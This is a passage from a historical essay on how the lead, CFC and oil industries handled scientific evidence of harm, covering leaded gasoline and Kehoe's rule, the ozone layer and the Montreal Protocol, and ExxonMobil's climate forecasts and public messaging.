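Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that putting the additive in all American gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year. He was not certain this would poison anyone, but he wanted proof that it would not. Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard and a leading authority on industrial poisons, accepted that a factory might control its lead, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

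Defenders of leaded gasoline had evidence too. A Navy officer reported about ten long flights on fuel with three or four times the usual dose of the additive, with no apparent harm to the crews. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, found nothing in the statistics of large cities to justify a ban. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department said that health officers in his state had found no cases of poisoning. But Rosner and Markowitz discovered that Hayhurst was a consultant to Ethyl and had written an unsigned editorial in the association's journal supporting the claim of "complete safety". Some critics of the fuel also had interests at stake; one who complained about the Bureau of Mines owned a rival car company.

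### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor from Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate its plants, told the conference that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should throw away such a useful material "on the basis of opinions". He blamed some of the reported poisonings on "hysteria" that the newspapers had caused.

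Most of the health officials there held a similar view, which sounds reasonable because a government that banned every suspected product would ban many harmless ones. But Kehoe's rule is much stricter than *p* × *L* > *C*, under which a large enough loss justifies precautions even when harm is unlikely. Kehoe wanted critics to show that harm was nearly certain, no matter how large it might be. With a poison that builds up slowly, they could show this only after people had been breathing it for years.

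*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on the work of Alan Loeb, who named the rule after Kehoe. Loeb pointed out that Ethyl benefited from the rule whether or not its fuel was safe. If the fuel was safe, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was dangerous, proving so would take a long time, during which the public bore the risk.

Much then depended on who investigated the hazard. Henderson told the conference that the companies had asked him in 1922 to investigate, but dropped the matter when he and other scientists wanted a free hand. Ethyl's representative replied that the company had gone to the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University instead. The conference voted for a new investigation by seven experts, to be paid for only with public money.

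### Seven months of research

The seven experts, who had until January, examined 252 men in Ohio: 134 drivers and garage or filling station workers who were regularly around leaded gasoline, 57 similar men who were not, and 61 factory workers who breathed a lot of lead dust. In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), Howell, Chesney and colleagues reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, as long as the states regulated it properly.

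They don't seem to have been acting for the industry. One of them, David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, had criticized the Bureau of Mines report. They admitted that they had studied few people for a short time, and that even the slight storage of lead they had observed might eventually cause chronic disease. They urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research, which they thought existing methods were good enough to do.

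The Public Health Service did not continue the research. Kehoe later explained that, without evidence of immediate danger, the industry rather than the public should pay for further studies. In effect, the committee's warning became a reason to let Ethyl investigate itself.

### One man's laboratory

For roughly the next forty years, most American research on lead came from Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director. The lead industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He once described his laboratory as "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead.

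His main finding was that everyone had lead in their bodies, which he took to mean that some lead was natural and harmless. But his comparison groups had also been exposed to lead. The first was workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead but worked in the same buildings. When critics objected, he tested villagers in rural Mexico, who turned out to be eating from dishes that contained lead. He had an early hint of this problem in 1925, when the untreated animals in one of his experiments absorbed lead from cans of the additive stored nearby.

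Kehoe may well have believed what he said. The industry did not need him to lie if it could give a researcher whose sincere views suited it more money than anyone else in the field received. This process is known as industrial selection. The cigarette companies adopted their tobacco strategy nearly thirty years after Kehoe proposed his rule. They faced rival researchers from the start, while Ethyl faced hardly any until the 1960s.

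### Patterson's clean room

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth when he found far more lead in his samples than theory predicted. Much of it came from the air, the water and his chemicals. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, and then measured lead in Greenland ice, fish from the deep Pacific and mummies from before the Iron Age.

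In a 1965 paper, Patterson wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", and estimated that people carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech's *Getting Lead Out*. Kehoe called such levels normal, but they were only typical. He reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that Patterson would display what Kehoe saw as his ignorance of biology. But Kehoe also conceded that nobody could hide the issue.

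Kehoe and Patterson both testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased despite the growth in traffic. Patterson cited figures from a separate air-sampling network that showed it had. Muskie asked Kehoe whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level that caused obvious poisoning. Kehoe doubted that many people would be as certain as he was, but said he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". Patterson argued that the harm increased gradually with the dose, with no sharp line between safety and poisoning.

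Patterson had shown that the lead came from human activity, but he had much less evidence that it was making people ill. By his own account, he still suffered for his claims. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, he recalled that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money in the hope of favorable results. Afterwards, he wrote, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to have him fired. The letter is the only evidence for most of this, and it does not prove that Ethyl was responsible for the later events.

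When the National Academy of Sciences studied airborne lead for the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), it left Patterson off the committee and hired Kehoe and several scientists from DuPont and Ethyl as consultants. A DuPont scientist who had long maintained that the additive was harmless drafted two important sections. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that airborne lead below a certain concentration added to the lead in people's blood.

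The EPA still proposed health-based limits that February. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would publicly support the limits, and that few published studies backed them up.

### Needleman's teeth

Herbert Needleman, who wrote the 1998 history of Kehoe and Patterson, helped supply the missing evidence. A blood test can miss lead that a child absorbed years earlier, so he collected baby teeth, which store it. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on tests of intelligence, speech and language, although none had shown signs of lead poisoning.

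Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Other scientists had good reason to examine this result closely, because children who absorb more lead may also be poorer or live in worse housing, which could affect their scores. A lead industry research group asked Needleman for his data, and he refused. The psychologist Claire Ernhart published a critical paper and testified against the study before the EPA, which reviewed the criticisms and upheld his findings.

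In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, both of whom had been expert witnesses for the makers of tetraethyl lead, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. The University of Pittsburgh at first refused to hold public hearings but agreed to after protests from faculty and hundreds of scientists. Its committee unanimously found no misconduct. This account comes from an admiring profile by Liza Gross, printed inside Needleman's own article *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008), and his accusers would no doubt describe the events differently.

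### 824 million IQ points

The government began to restrict lead in gasoline in 1973 and finished removing it in 1996. It acted partly to protect health and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. The average level of lead in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per deciliter in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s.

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that lead had cost Americans alive in 2015 about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. Those born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most by their estimate, an average of 5.9 each. They used blood tests of young children from national surveys that began in 1976, and estimated earlier lead levels from sales of leaded gasoline. They then applied published estimates of how many IQ points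 children lose at each level of lead.

Losing a few IQ points makes little difference to most people, but it matters more at the bottom of the scale. About 2.3 percent of people normally score below 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability. If everyone lost 5.9 points, the share would rise to about 5.4 percent.

The total includes lead from paint and pipes, although McFarland and colleagues consider gasoline the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. It leaves out other kinds of harm, such as damage to mental health, which the same three researchers studied later. Duke University's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports that the generation born between 1965 and 1980 probably suffered the greatest mental health losses too.

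### How much of the delay was the industry's doing

The companies' role is best documented in the control of information. Ethyl obtained a veto over government research, employed a health official who posed as independent, and paid for most of the studies that could have shown its product was harmful. Industry scientists later helped write the report meant to advise the government.

But officials made some of the most important decisions themselves. The Public Health Service was already inclined to rely on the industry's data in 1922, before the Surgeon General had written to DuPont about the additive. He had no legal power to ban it, and the government did not fund the research its own committee had asked for. That last decision probably mattered most, because it left the research to Kehoe. The failure extended beyond the United States. By the 1970s and 1980s virtually every country was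 adding lead to gasoline, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, though Kehoe's work was also influential abroad.

Leaded gasoline was also useful at a time when people feared that oil would run out. It is less clear whether the country needed lead to get the same benefit. In *Ethyl lead gas history*, the historian William Kovarik argues that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative. Kettering himself told the 1925 conference that alcohol and some other fuels could prevent knock, though they may not have been as cheap or as plentiful.

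Scientists were genuinely uncertain about the danger, but the public did not hear all of their doubts. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote to a government official in May 1925 that the more he worked with it, the more confused he became about whether it endangered the public. He was convinced that there was some hazard, and asked the official to keep his remarks confidential. Hayhurst wrote to the same official that month about a colleague who thought lead did not belong in the human body. Hayhurst said he quite agreed with the colleague, but was afraid that human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

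## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1988

Thomas Midgley, who washed his hands in tetraethyl lead for reporters, also led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the late 1920s. Refrigerators at the time ran on toxic or flammable gases. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, which Midgley demonstrated in 1930 by inhaling some in front of an audience and using it to blow out a candle. This time he was right that the product was safe to breathe. DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon, and by the early 1970s manufacturers were using them in air conditioners, foam and, above all, spray cans.

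In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. They had no observed damage or victims to cite, whereas critics of leaded gasoline could cite the deaths of factory workers.

### A prediction from chemistry

The ozone layer lies about 10 to 20 miles up, in the stratosphere, and absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The CFC industry paid for some of the work that led to the warning. Richard Ward, a DuPont chemist, recounts in *The Future of Fluorocarbons* that companies began a research program in the early 1970s to find out what CFCs did to the environment. James Lovelock, a British scientist, found the gases in the open air with a detector that could pick up a few parts per trillion. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered where the gases ended up.

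He and his colleague Mario Molina gave their answer in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). CFCs hardly react with anything, which is why they are safe in a kitchen. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them, so they drift upward until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

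In the first reaction, the chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine passes that atom to a loose oxygen atom and is then free to attack more ozone. Rowland predicted that one chlorine atom could remove thousands of ozone molecules, according to Science News' *Freon*, so a fairly small amount of CFCs could do a lot of harm.

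Molina and Rowland thought CFCs might stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If those figures are average lifetimes, between 29 and 72 percent of the gas would still be there 50 years after production ended.

Chemists had studied these reactions in the laboratory, but nobody had yet measured them in the stratosphere or shown that ozone was declining. Ozone also varies naturally, partly with the sun's 11-year cycle, so a loss of a percent or two would have been hard to recognize. Under Kehoe's rule, governments would have had to wait for visible damage before acting, and the damage would then have lasted for decades.

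### The industry replies

DuPont's Raymond McCarthy told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative" and had no concrete evidence behind it, according to Multinational Monitor (1990). He was right that nobody had observed any loss of ozone, but the theory was more than speculation because it was based on reactions that chemists could reproduce.

In 1975 DuPont took out full-page newspaper advertisements. In one, quoted by the campaign group EIA in *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, the company said that more facts were needed "before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence". In another, in the New York Times of June 30, it said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. Kehoe had made much the same offer on behalf of the lead companies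 fifty years earlier. DuPont did not specify what evidence would be reputable enough, or who would decide.

Greenpeace's *Du Pont* (1997) includes the text of that advertisement. According to Greenpeace, a trade magazine reported in July 1975 that DuPont's chairman had called the theory "a science fiction tale", "a load of rubbish" and "utter nonsense". This quotation needs some caution, because Greenpeace was campaigning against the company and joined the three phrases with ellipses. EIA attributes a slightly different phrase, "pure science fiction", to an unnamed senior official. EIA also gives a third-hand account, taken from the New York Times, that the magazine *Aerosol Age* had implied that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. The signed advertisements are better evidence of DuPont's position, and they are far more polite.

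The industry also hired Richard Scorer, a British professor of theoretical mechanics, to promote its view. According to LitCharts' summary of *Merchants of Doubt*, a book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, aerosol makers paid for him to tour the United States. If Scorer was sincere, the industry was closer to choosing a scientist who already agreed with it than to bribing one.

Trade associations also gave scientists more than $5 million in research grants. Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012), which also draws on Oreskes and Conway, suggests that the associations hoped for results that would contradict Molina and Rowland. That resembles the tobacco strategy, but here the science really was unsettled, and more research was reasonable to ask for. The companies also had much less control over the results than Ethyl had over research on lead, because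 the government was funding its own studies and had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence.

### Giving up the spray can

In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on spray cans that used CFCs, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) records. Campaigners concentrated on sprays because sprays accounted for over half of the CFCs Americans used. Sprays also release CFCs with every use, while a refrigerator holds them in sealed coils until it leaks or someone scraps it.

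The warning soon reached the general public. In February 1975, 43 million people watched an episode of the sitcom *All in the Family* that brought up the danger of hair spray. That June, Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon became the first state to pass a ban. Aerosol sales fell steeply well before any federal rule took effect. The recession of the mid-1970s may explain some of the fall, but many shoppers were clearly avoiding a danger that nobody had yet observed.

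This counts against the idea that people can't take an unprecedented danger seriously. But it was an easy case, because the harm was cancer, which people already dreaded, and anyone could do something about it by buying a roll-on deodorant, which cost no more than a spray. People who disliked government regulation could also believe the warning without having to accept any.

The National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the theory was probably right. It estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the world's ozone, with a range from 2 to 20 percent, but thought the government could wait up to two years before regulating. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. A few other countries followed, generally with milder rules. DuPont later acknowledged in a position statement that world production of CFCs fell as a result.

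### The pressure comes off

The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foam, and for several years governments seemed unlikely to go further. In 1979 DuPont correctly pointed out that nobody had yet detected any ozone depletion. The Academy's estimate of the eventual loss rose to about 16 percent that year, then dropped to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984, as chemists revised their measurements of the reactions. The Reagan administration was reluctant to impose new rules. DuPont had been looking for substitutes since the 1970s but stopped in the early 1980s.

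Four years after the ban, Rowland showed a visiting reporter a clipping about a company that had put $10 million into a new Freon plant. He said he felt as if "we had circled the board and returned to Square One", according to David Lipsky's *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*.

### A hole nobody predicted

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Molina and Rowland had expected a gradual thinning, mostly much higher up. In winter, a ring of strong winds traps very cold air over Antarctica, and clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone quickly when sunlight returns in spring.

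Researchers did not know at first what had caused the ozone hole, and some attributed it to changing winds or the sun. In September 1987, while aircraft were still flying through the hole to investigate, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required wealthy countries to halve their production of CFCs over roughly a decade. The flights then produced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

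New Statesman (2012) argues that science isn't enough to spur action and that "you need a disaster". The ozone hole did help, even though its cause was still in dispute when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. But Americans had given up most CFC spray cans in the 1970s without a disaster. People may have needed one only to accept rules on refrigerators and air conditioners, which were harder to replace.

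### Evidence or profit

Between 1986 and 1988, DuPont went from opposing further limits on CFCs to calling for their abolition. The company attributed this to the science. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, the company had promising alternatives, and a treaty could create a market for them. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the political effect of the ozone hole and to the threat of American regulation.

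The dates offer a way to test the two explanations.

| Date | What DuPont did | Evidence at the time | DuPont's interests at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Stopped looking for substitutes | Forecasts of ozone loss were falling | New US rules seemed unlikely |
| Fall 1986 | Accepted international limits on CFCs | Scientists knew of the hole but disputed its cause | US rules seemed likely, and a treaty would also bind foreign rivals |
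| March 4, 1988 | Refused to stop production | Flights had linked the hole to chlorine | The treaty already required a 50 percent cut |
| March 24, 1988 | Called for a total phase-out | A panel had just found losses far from Antarctica | Much the same, but stricter rules had become likelier |

DuPont's actions in the early 1980s fit both explanations. Its change of position in 1986 fits the profit explanation better, because the evidence against CFCs was still incomplete. The NRDC had sued the Environmental Protection Agency to make it decide whether to regulate, so American companies faced possible rules that their foreign competitors would escape. Richard Barnett, who spoke for an alliance of companies that made and used CFCs, was open about this in the New York Times that November, writing that the industry supported international action but would resist "premature, unilateral action"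 by the United States.

DuPont's change of position in March 1988 is harder to explain by profit. Three senators had asked the company to keep its promise of 1975. On March 4 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organized by NASA, published its reanalysis of the world's ozone records. After allowing for natural variation, the panel found that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986 over a broad band of the Northern Hemisphere that includes most of the United States and Europe. Nine days later DuPont called for a total phase-out. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that the company said recent findings on global depletion had convinced it that the treaty's 50 percent cut was too weak.

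The panel's report explains the timing of DuPont's reversal much better than profit alone does. The company's factories, patents and customers were the same on March 24 as on March 4. If profit had been its only motive, it could have called for a phase-out in its reply to the senators and taken credit for keeping its word.

Profit helps explain why DuPont could accept the evidence against CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, while a cigarette company that accepted the evidence on smoking would have been giving up its main business. DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes for several times the price of CFCs. It could therefore profit from a rule that campaigners wanted for other reasons. During the treaty negotiations, some Europeans suspected the United States of using an environmental scare to help its chemical industry.

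The two explanations are also hard to separate, because the panel's report made a stricter treaty more likely, and a company that expects a ban may gain by being the first to support it. Almost any strong evidence of harm will change a company's interests in this way. A better test would compare DuPont with other producers that read the same report but had no substitutes ready. DuPont's change of mind added little to the evidence about CFCs from the panel's measurements.

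People continued to dismiss the theory after the world's largest CFC producer stopped disputing it. In 1989 Rogelio Maduro called it a fraud in a magazine backed by the fringe politician Lyndon LaRouche, and he later expanded the argument into a book. According to New Statesman, when MIT scientists invited Molina to speak at a forum before the Rio environmental summit in 1992, a Brazilian meteorologist spoke first and told the audience that the theory was a sham. By then the producer had committed to replacing CFCs, so its interests can't explain the doubts that remained.

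### The world avoided

In 2009 Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and his colleagues used a computer model to estimate what would have happened if CFCs had never been regulated. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. In a city such as Washington, the summer sun of 2065 would have burned fair skin in about five minutes.

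Paul Young of Lancaster University and his colleagues extended the idea in 2021 to include the effect on plants. They estimated that ultraviolet damage would have left plants and soils holding much less carbon, and that the extra carbon dioxide in the air would have warmed the world by a further 0.5 to 1°C by 2100. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so their direct warming would have added to this.

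Because none of this happened, the original warning can now look exaggerated. But the simulations assume that CFC production would have kept growing for decades as the damage mounted. That is hard to believe, since the public had already given up hair spray because of a prediction. Without the treaty, countries would probably have reached a later, more hurried agreement, so the figures are a better guide to how bad the danger could have become than to how much harm the treaty prevented.

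### Recovery so far

Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than that because the chemicals last so long. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen only about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared, the World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

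Weather changes the size of the ozone hole considerably from year to year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to an unusually strong and persistent ring of winds around Antarctica. People could cite 2025 to argue that the problem is over, or 2026 to argue that the treaty has failed. Newman, quoted in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimates that the 2026 hole, which covered 10.5 million square miles at its largest, could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their peak.

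The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up to make other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of these would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. The emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

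## Oil companies and climate change

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, which were a small part of its business. But any serious attempt to limit global warming threatens ExxonMobil's main business, because burning oil, gas and coal releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere. ExxonMobil was formed in 1999, when Exxon merged with Mobil, another large oil company. Exxon was formerly Standard Oil of New Jersey, one of Ethyl's founders, and took its new name in 1972.

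Researchers have studied this case more thoroughly than leaded gasoline or CFCs. They have tried to quantify what the companies knew, what they told the public, whom they paid, and whether any of it changed beliefs or laws. The evidence is very good on what the companies knew and said publicly, but much poorer on whether they changed beliefs or laws.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, showed the company's top managers a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon soon started its own climate research, and in 1982 it sent managers a temperature forecast in a briefing marked for company use only.

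*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the company's forecasts with later temperatures. It covers 16 projections from seven internal memos and five scientific papers, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Between 63 and 83 percent of the company's projections matched later temperatures within the margin of error, depending on the method of comparison.

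They also gave each projection a skill score, which shows how much better it did than a forecast of no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of a forecast of no change)

The score measures how much closer a projection comes to the actual warming than a forecast of no change does. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, a forecast of no change is wrong by 0.20°C. A projection of 0.25°C is wrong by only 0.05°C, so it scores 75 percent. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than a forecast of no change scores below zero. The company's projections averaged 67 percent, and the academic and government ones averaged 69 percent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

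The campaigners' slogan "Exxon knew" slightly overstates this evidence. Nobody in 1982 could be sure that a forecast for 2019 would come true, and the company's earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming. Its scientists were also less sure how much harm the warming would do. Of 17 internal documents that contained a position on whether the effects would be serious, six expressed acceptance that they would be and eight expressed both acceptance and doubt. But the scores do show that Exxon's staff gave its managers a good forecast, about the same as the one governments were getting from their own staff.

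Two of the three researchers, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, have advised plaintiffs in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their oil shares. Supran and colleagues disclose that their funders included the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has accused Exxon of deceiving the public. These interests matter less here than they might elsewhere, because anyone can repeat the calculation using the public memos and temperature records.

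### What the companies told newspaper readers

In 1988 an Exxon spokesman, Joseph Carlson, wrote in an internal memo that the company should "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions regarding the potential enhanced greenhouse effect". This is close to the tobacco companies' strategy, although scientists were then still unsure about much, including how fast the world would warm.

Mobil reached the public mainly through advertisements. From 1972 it regularly bought space on the opinion page of the New York Times on Thursdays for short essays that looked like editorials. In one from 1993, "Apocalypse no", Mobil complained of "media hype proclaiming that the sky was falling". It quoted the physicist S. Fred Singer, who had also disputed the damage to the ozone layer, as saying that modest warming might do more good than harm.

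Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, said in 1997 that some of "today's prophets of doom" had predicted a new ice age in the 1970s. A few scientists had, but Supran and colleagues cite a review that found only about 14 percent of relevant papers from 1965 to 1977 predicted cooling. James Black, an Exxon scientist, had told the company's managers to expect warming.

Journalists published many of the internal memos in 2015. According to Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, ExxonMobil called their reports "deliberately cherry-picked" and told people to read the documents and make up their own minds. In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017) read 187 documents, including 36 of the New York Times advertisements, for *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They recorded whether each one expressed acceptance or doubt that people were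 warming the planet, that this was serious, and that it could be solved. They concluded that the company had misled the public.

In 2020 they searched 1,448 advertisements for any that dealt with warming and added the new ones they found. The table gives the combined results for all years. The first column counts only documents that took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused. The second counts those that took a position on any of the three questions.

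| Type of document | Accepted human-caused warming | Doubted that it could be solved |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 16 of 20 | 3 of 21 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 39 of 47 | 2 of 48 |
| Other publications | 23 of 35 | 9 of 36 |
| Advertisements | 23 of 61 | 45 of 77 |

The contrast is sharper between 1989 and 2004, when governments were deciding whether to act. Of the 39 advertisements from those years that took a position on human-caused warming, 28 expressed doubt and 8 accepted it.

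Many advertisements were about the cost of cutting emissions. Mobil warned in 1996 that "jobs and livelihoods are at stake". The experiments on solution aversion suggest that people tend to doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy, so these advertisements may have worked better than disputing the science. They are also harder to call deceptive, because the cost was a fair subject for debate.

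After 2004 the advertisements mostly stopped disputing the science and began to mention the "risks" of climate change, usually without saying that people were causing it. Executives were less careful, and in 2015 Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because the models "simply are not that good". Exxon had forecast in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

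### ExxonMobil's reply

Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, objected in the same journal that the study covered less than 3 percent of the available advertisements (Swarup 2020, *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*). The objection is weak because most of the others had nothing to do with climate. *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes 2020) puts the share of advertisements that took any position on human-caused warming at 4 percent or less.

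Swarup also argued that the study conflated two separate companies. Until 1999 Mobil placed most of the advertisements, while most of the internal memos and scientific papers came from Exxon. If so, the study partly contrasts what Exxon knew with what Mobil said, and a company does not mislead the public merely by disagreeing with a competitor's scientists.

Supran and Oreskes had two answers. The first was an internal Mobil report from 1983. Its writers thought carbon dioxide levels would probably double within the next century. They described estimates that this would warm the world by 3 to 6°F, and noted that melting ice might then flood many coastal cities. They pointed out that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. But they stressed "considerable scientific uncertainty", so the report shows that Mobil was aware of the danger rather than convinced of it.

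In 2000, after Exxon and Mobil merged, ExxonMobil published an advertisement calling climate models unreliable. By then the merged company employed both the scientists who had built Exxon's climate models and the people who wrote the advertisements.

ExxonMobil also cited Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on this kind of text analysis, who had written a critical review of the study. Supran and Oreskes pointed out that the company had paid her to write it for use in a lawsuit, which Swarup had not mentioned. They were right to object to that, but they also treated his whole comment as another example of the company spreading doubt, even though who paid for the review has no bearing on whether Exxon and Mobil were separate companies.

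### Who paid the skeptics

The industry also paid other organizations to speak against climate action. In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle tried to trace the money, using tax records from 2003 to 2010 for 91 American think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that opposed action on climate change. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year. Most of the groups also worked on other subjects, such as taxes and health care, and Brulle could not tell how much they spent on each. Some news reports nevertheless said that the groups spent nearly a billion dollars a year on fighting climate action.

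Brulle could trace only about $64 million a year, or 7 percent of the total, to 140 charitable foundations. Most of it came from conservative foundations rather than oil companies. ExxonMobil and foundations linked to the Koch family, who own a large oil and chemicals business, had been among the best-known funders, but they cut their visible giving around 2008. Meanwhile, more money came through Donors Trust and a sister fund, which pass on gifts without naming the donors. This might be the same money by another route, but Brulle had no way to find out.

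Justin Farrell, another sociologist, looked at what the groups did with their funding. For *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (2016), he collected 40,785 texts, totaling more than 39 million words, that 164 skeptical organizations produced between 1993 and 2013. He used software to sort the texts into themes based on which words tended to appear together, then compared organizations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations with those that had not.

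The organizations with corporate funding were more likely to produce texts meant to divide people over climate change. They also wrote about different topics, giving growing attention, for example, to the claim that carbon dioxide is good for plants and people. Farrell concluded that corporate money influenced what the groups wrote.

Alternatively, the companies may have picked groups that already wrote this way, as Ethyl may have picked Kehoe. Even with such industrial selection, the money would still matter, because it would let those groups publish more. But Farrell's data can't show what they would have written without it. He also used ExxonMobil and Koch money partly as a sign that a group belonged to the core of a network, so his results may reflect the influence of the other groups in the network as well as the money.

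Exxon also gave money to organizations that accept climate science. The New Republic's *Centrist Think Tanks Are Raking In Exxon Cash* lists $1.22 million in gifts to the Brookings Institution between 2016 and 2020. A company may give to such a group for access or respectability, so a donation is poor evidence of what the recipient says about warming.

Internal documents are better evidence of a company's intentions than its donations are. The New Republic's *For The Wall Street Journal, the Climate Call is Coming From Inside* summarizes Exxon papers that the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2023. According to the Journal, Rex Tillerson and other Exxon leaders tried to cast doubt on how severe the effects of warming would be. Exxon's scientists also supported research that questioned mainstream findings, even after the company had promised to stop funding groups that denied climate change.

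### The Kyoto Protocol and the Waxman-Markey bill

A company that wants to stop a law can lobby politicians directly, without changing the public's mind. In 1989 oil, car and electricity companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed limits on emissions. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, in 2001. The New Republic's *Exxon Mobil Is Twisting Itself in Knots to Justify Pumping Even More* quotes State Department notes for a meeting with the coalition, which credited it directly: "Potus rejected Kyoto in part based on input from you". ("Potus" is the president.)

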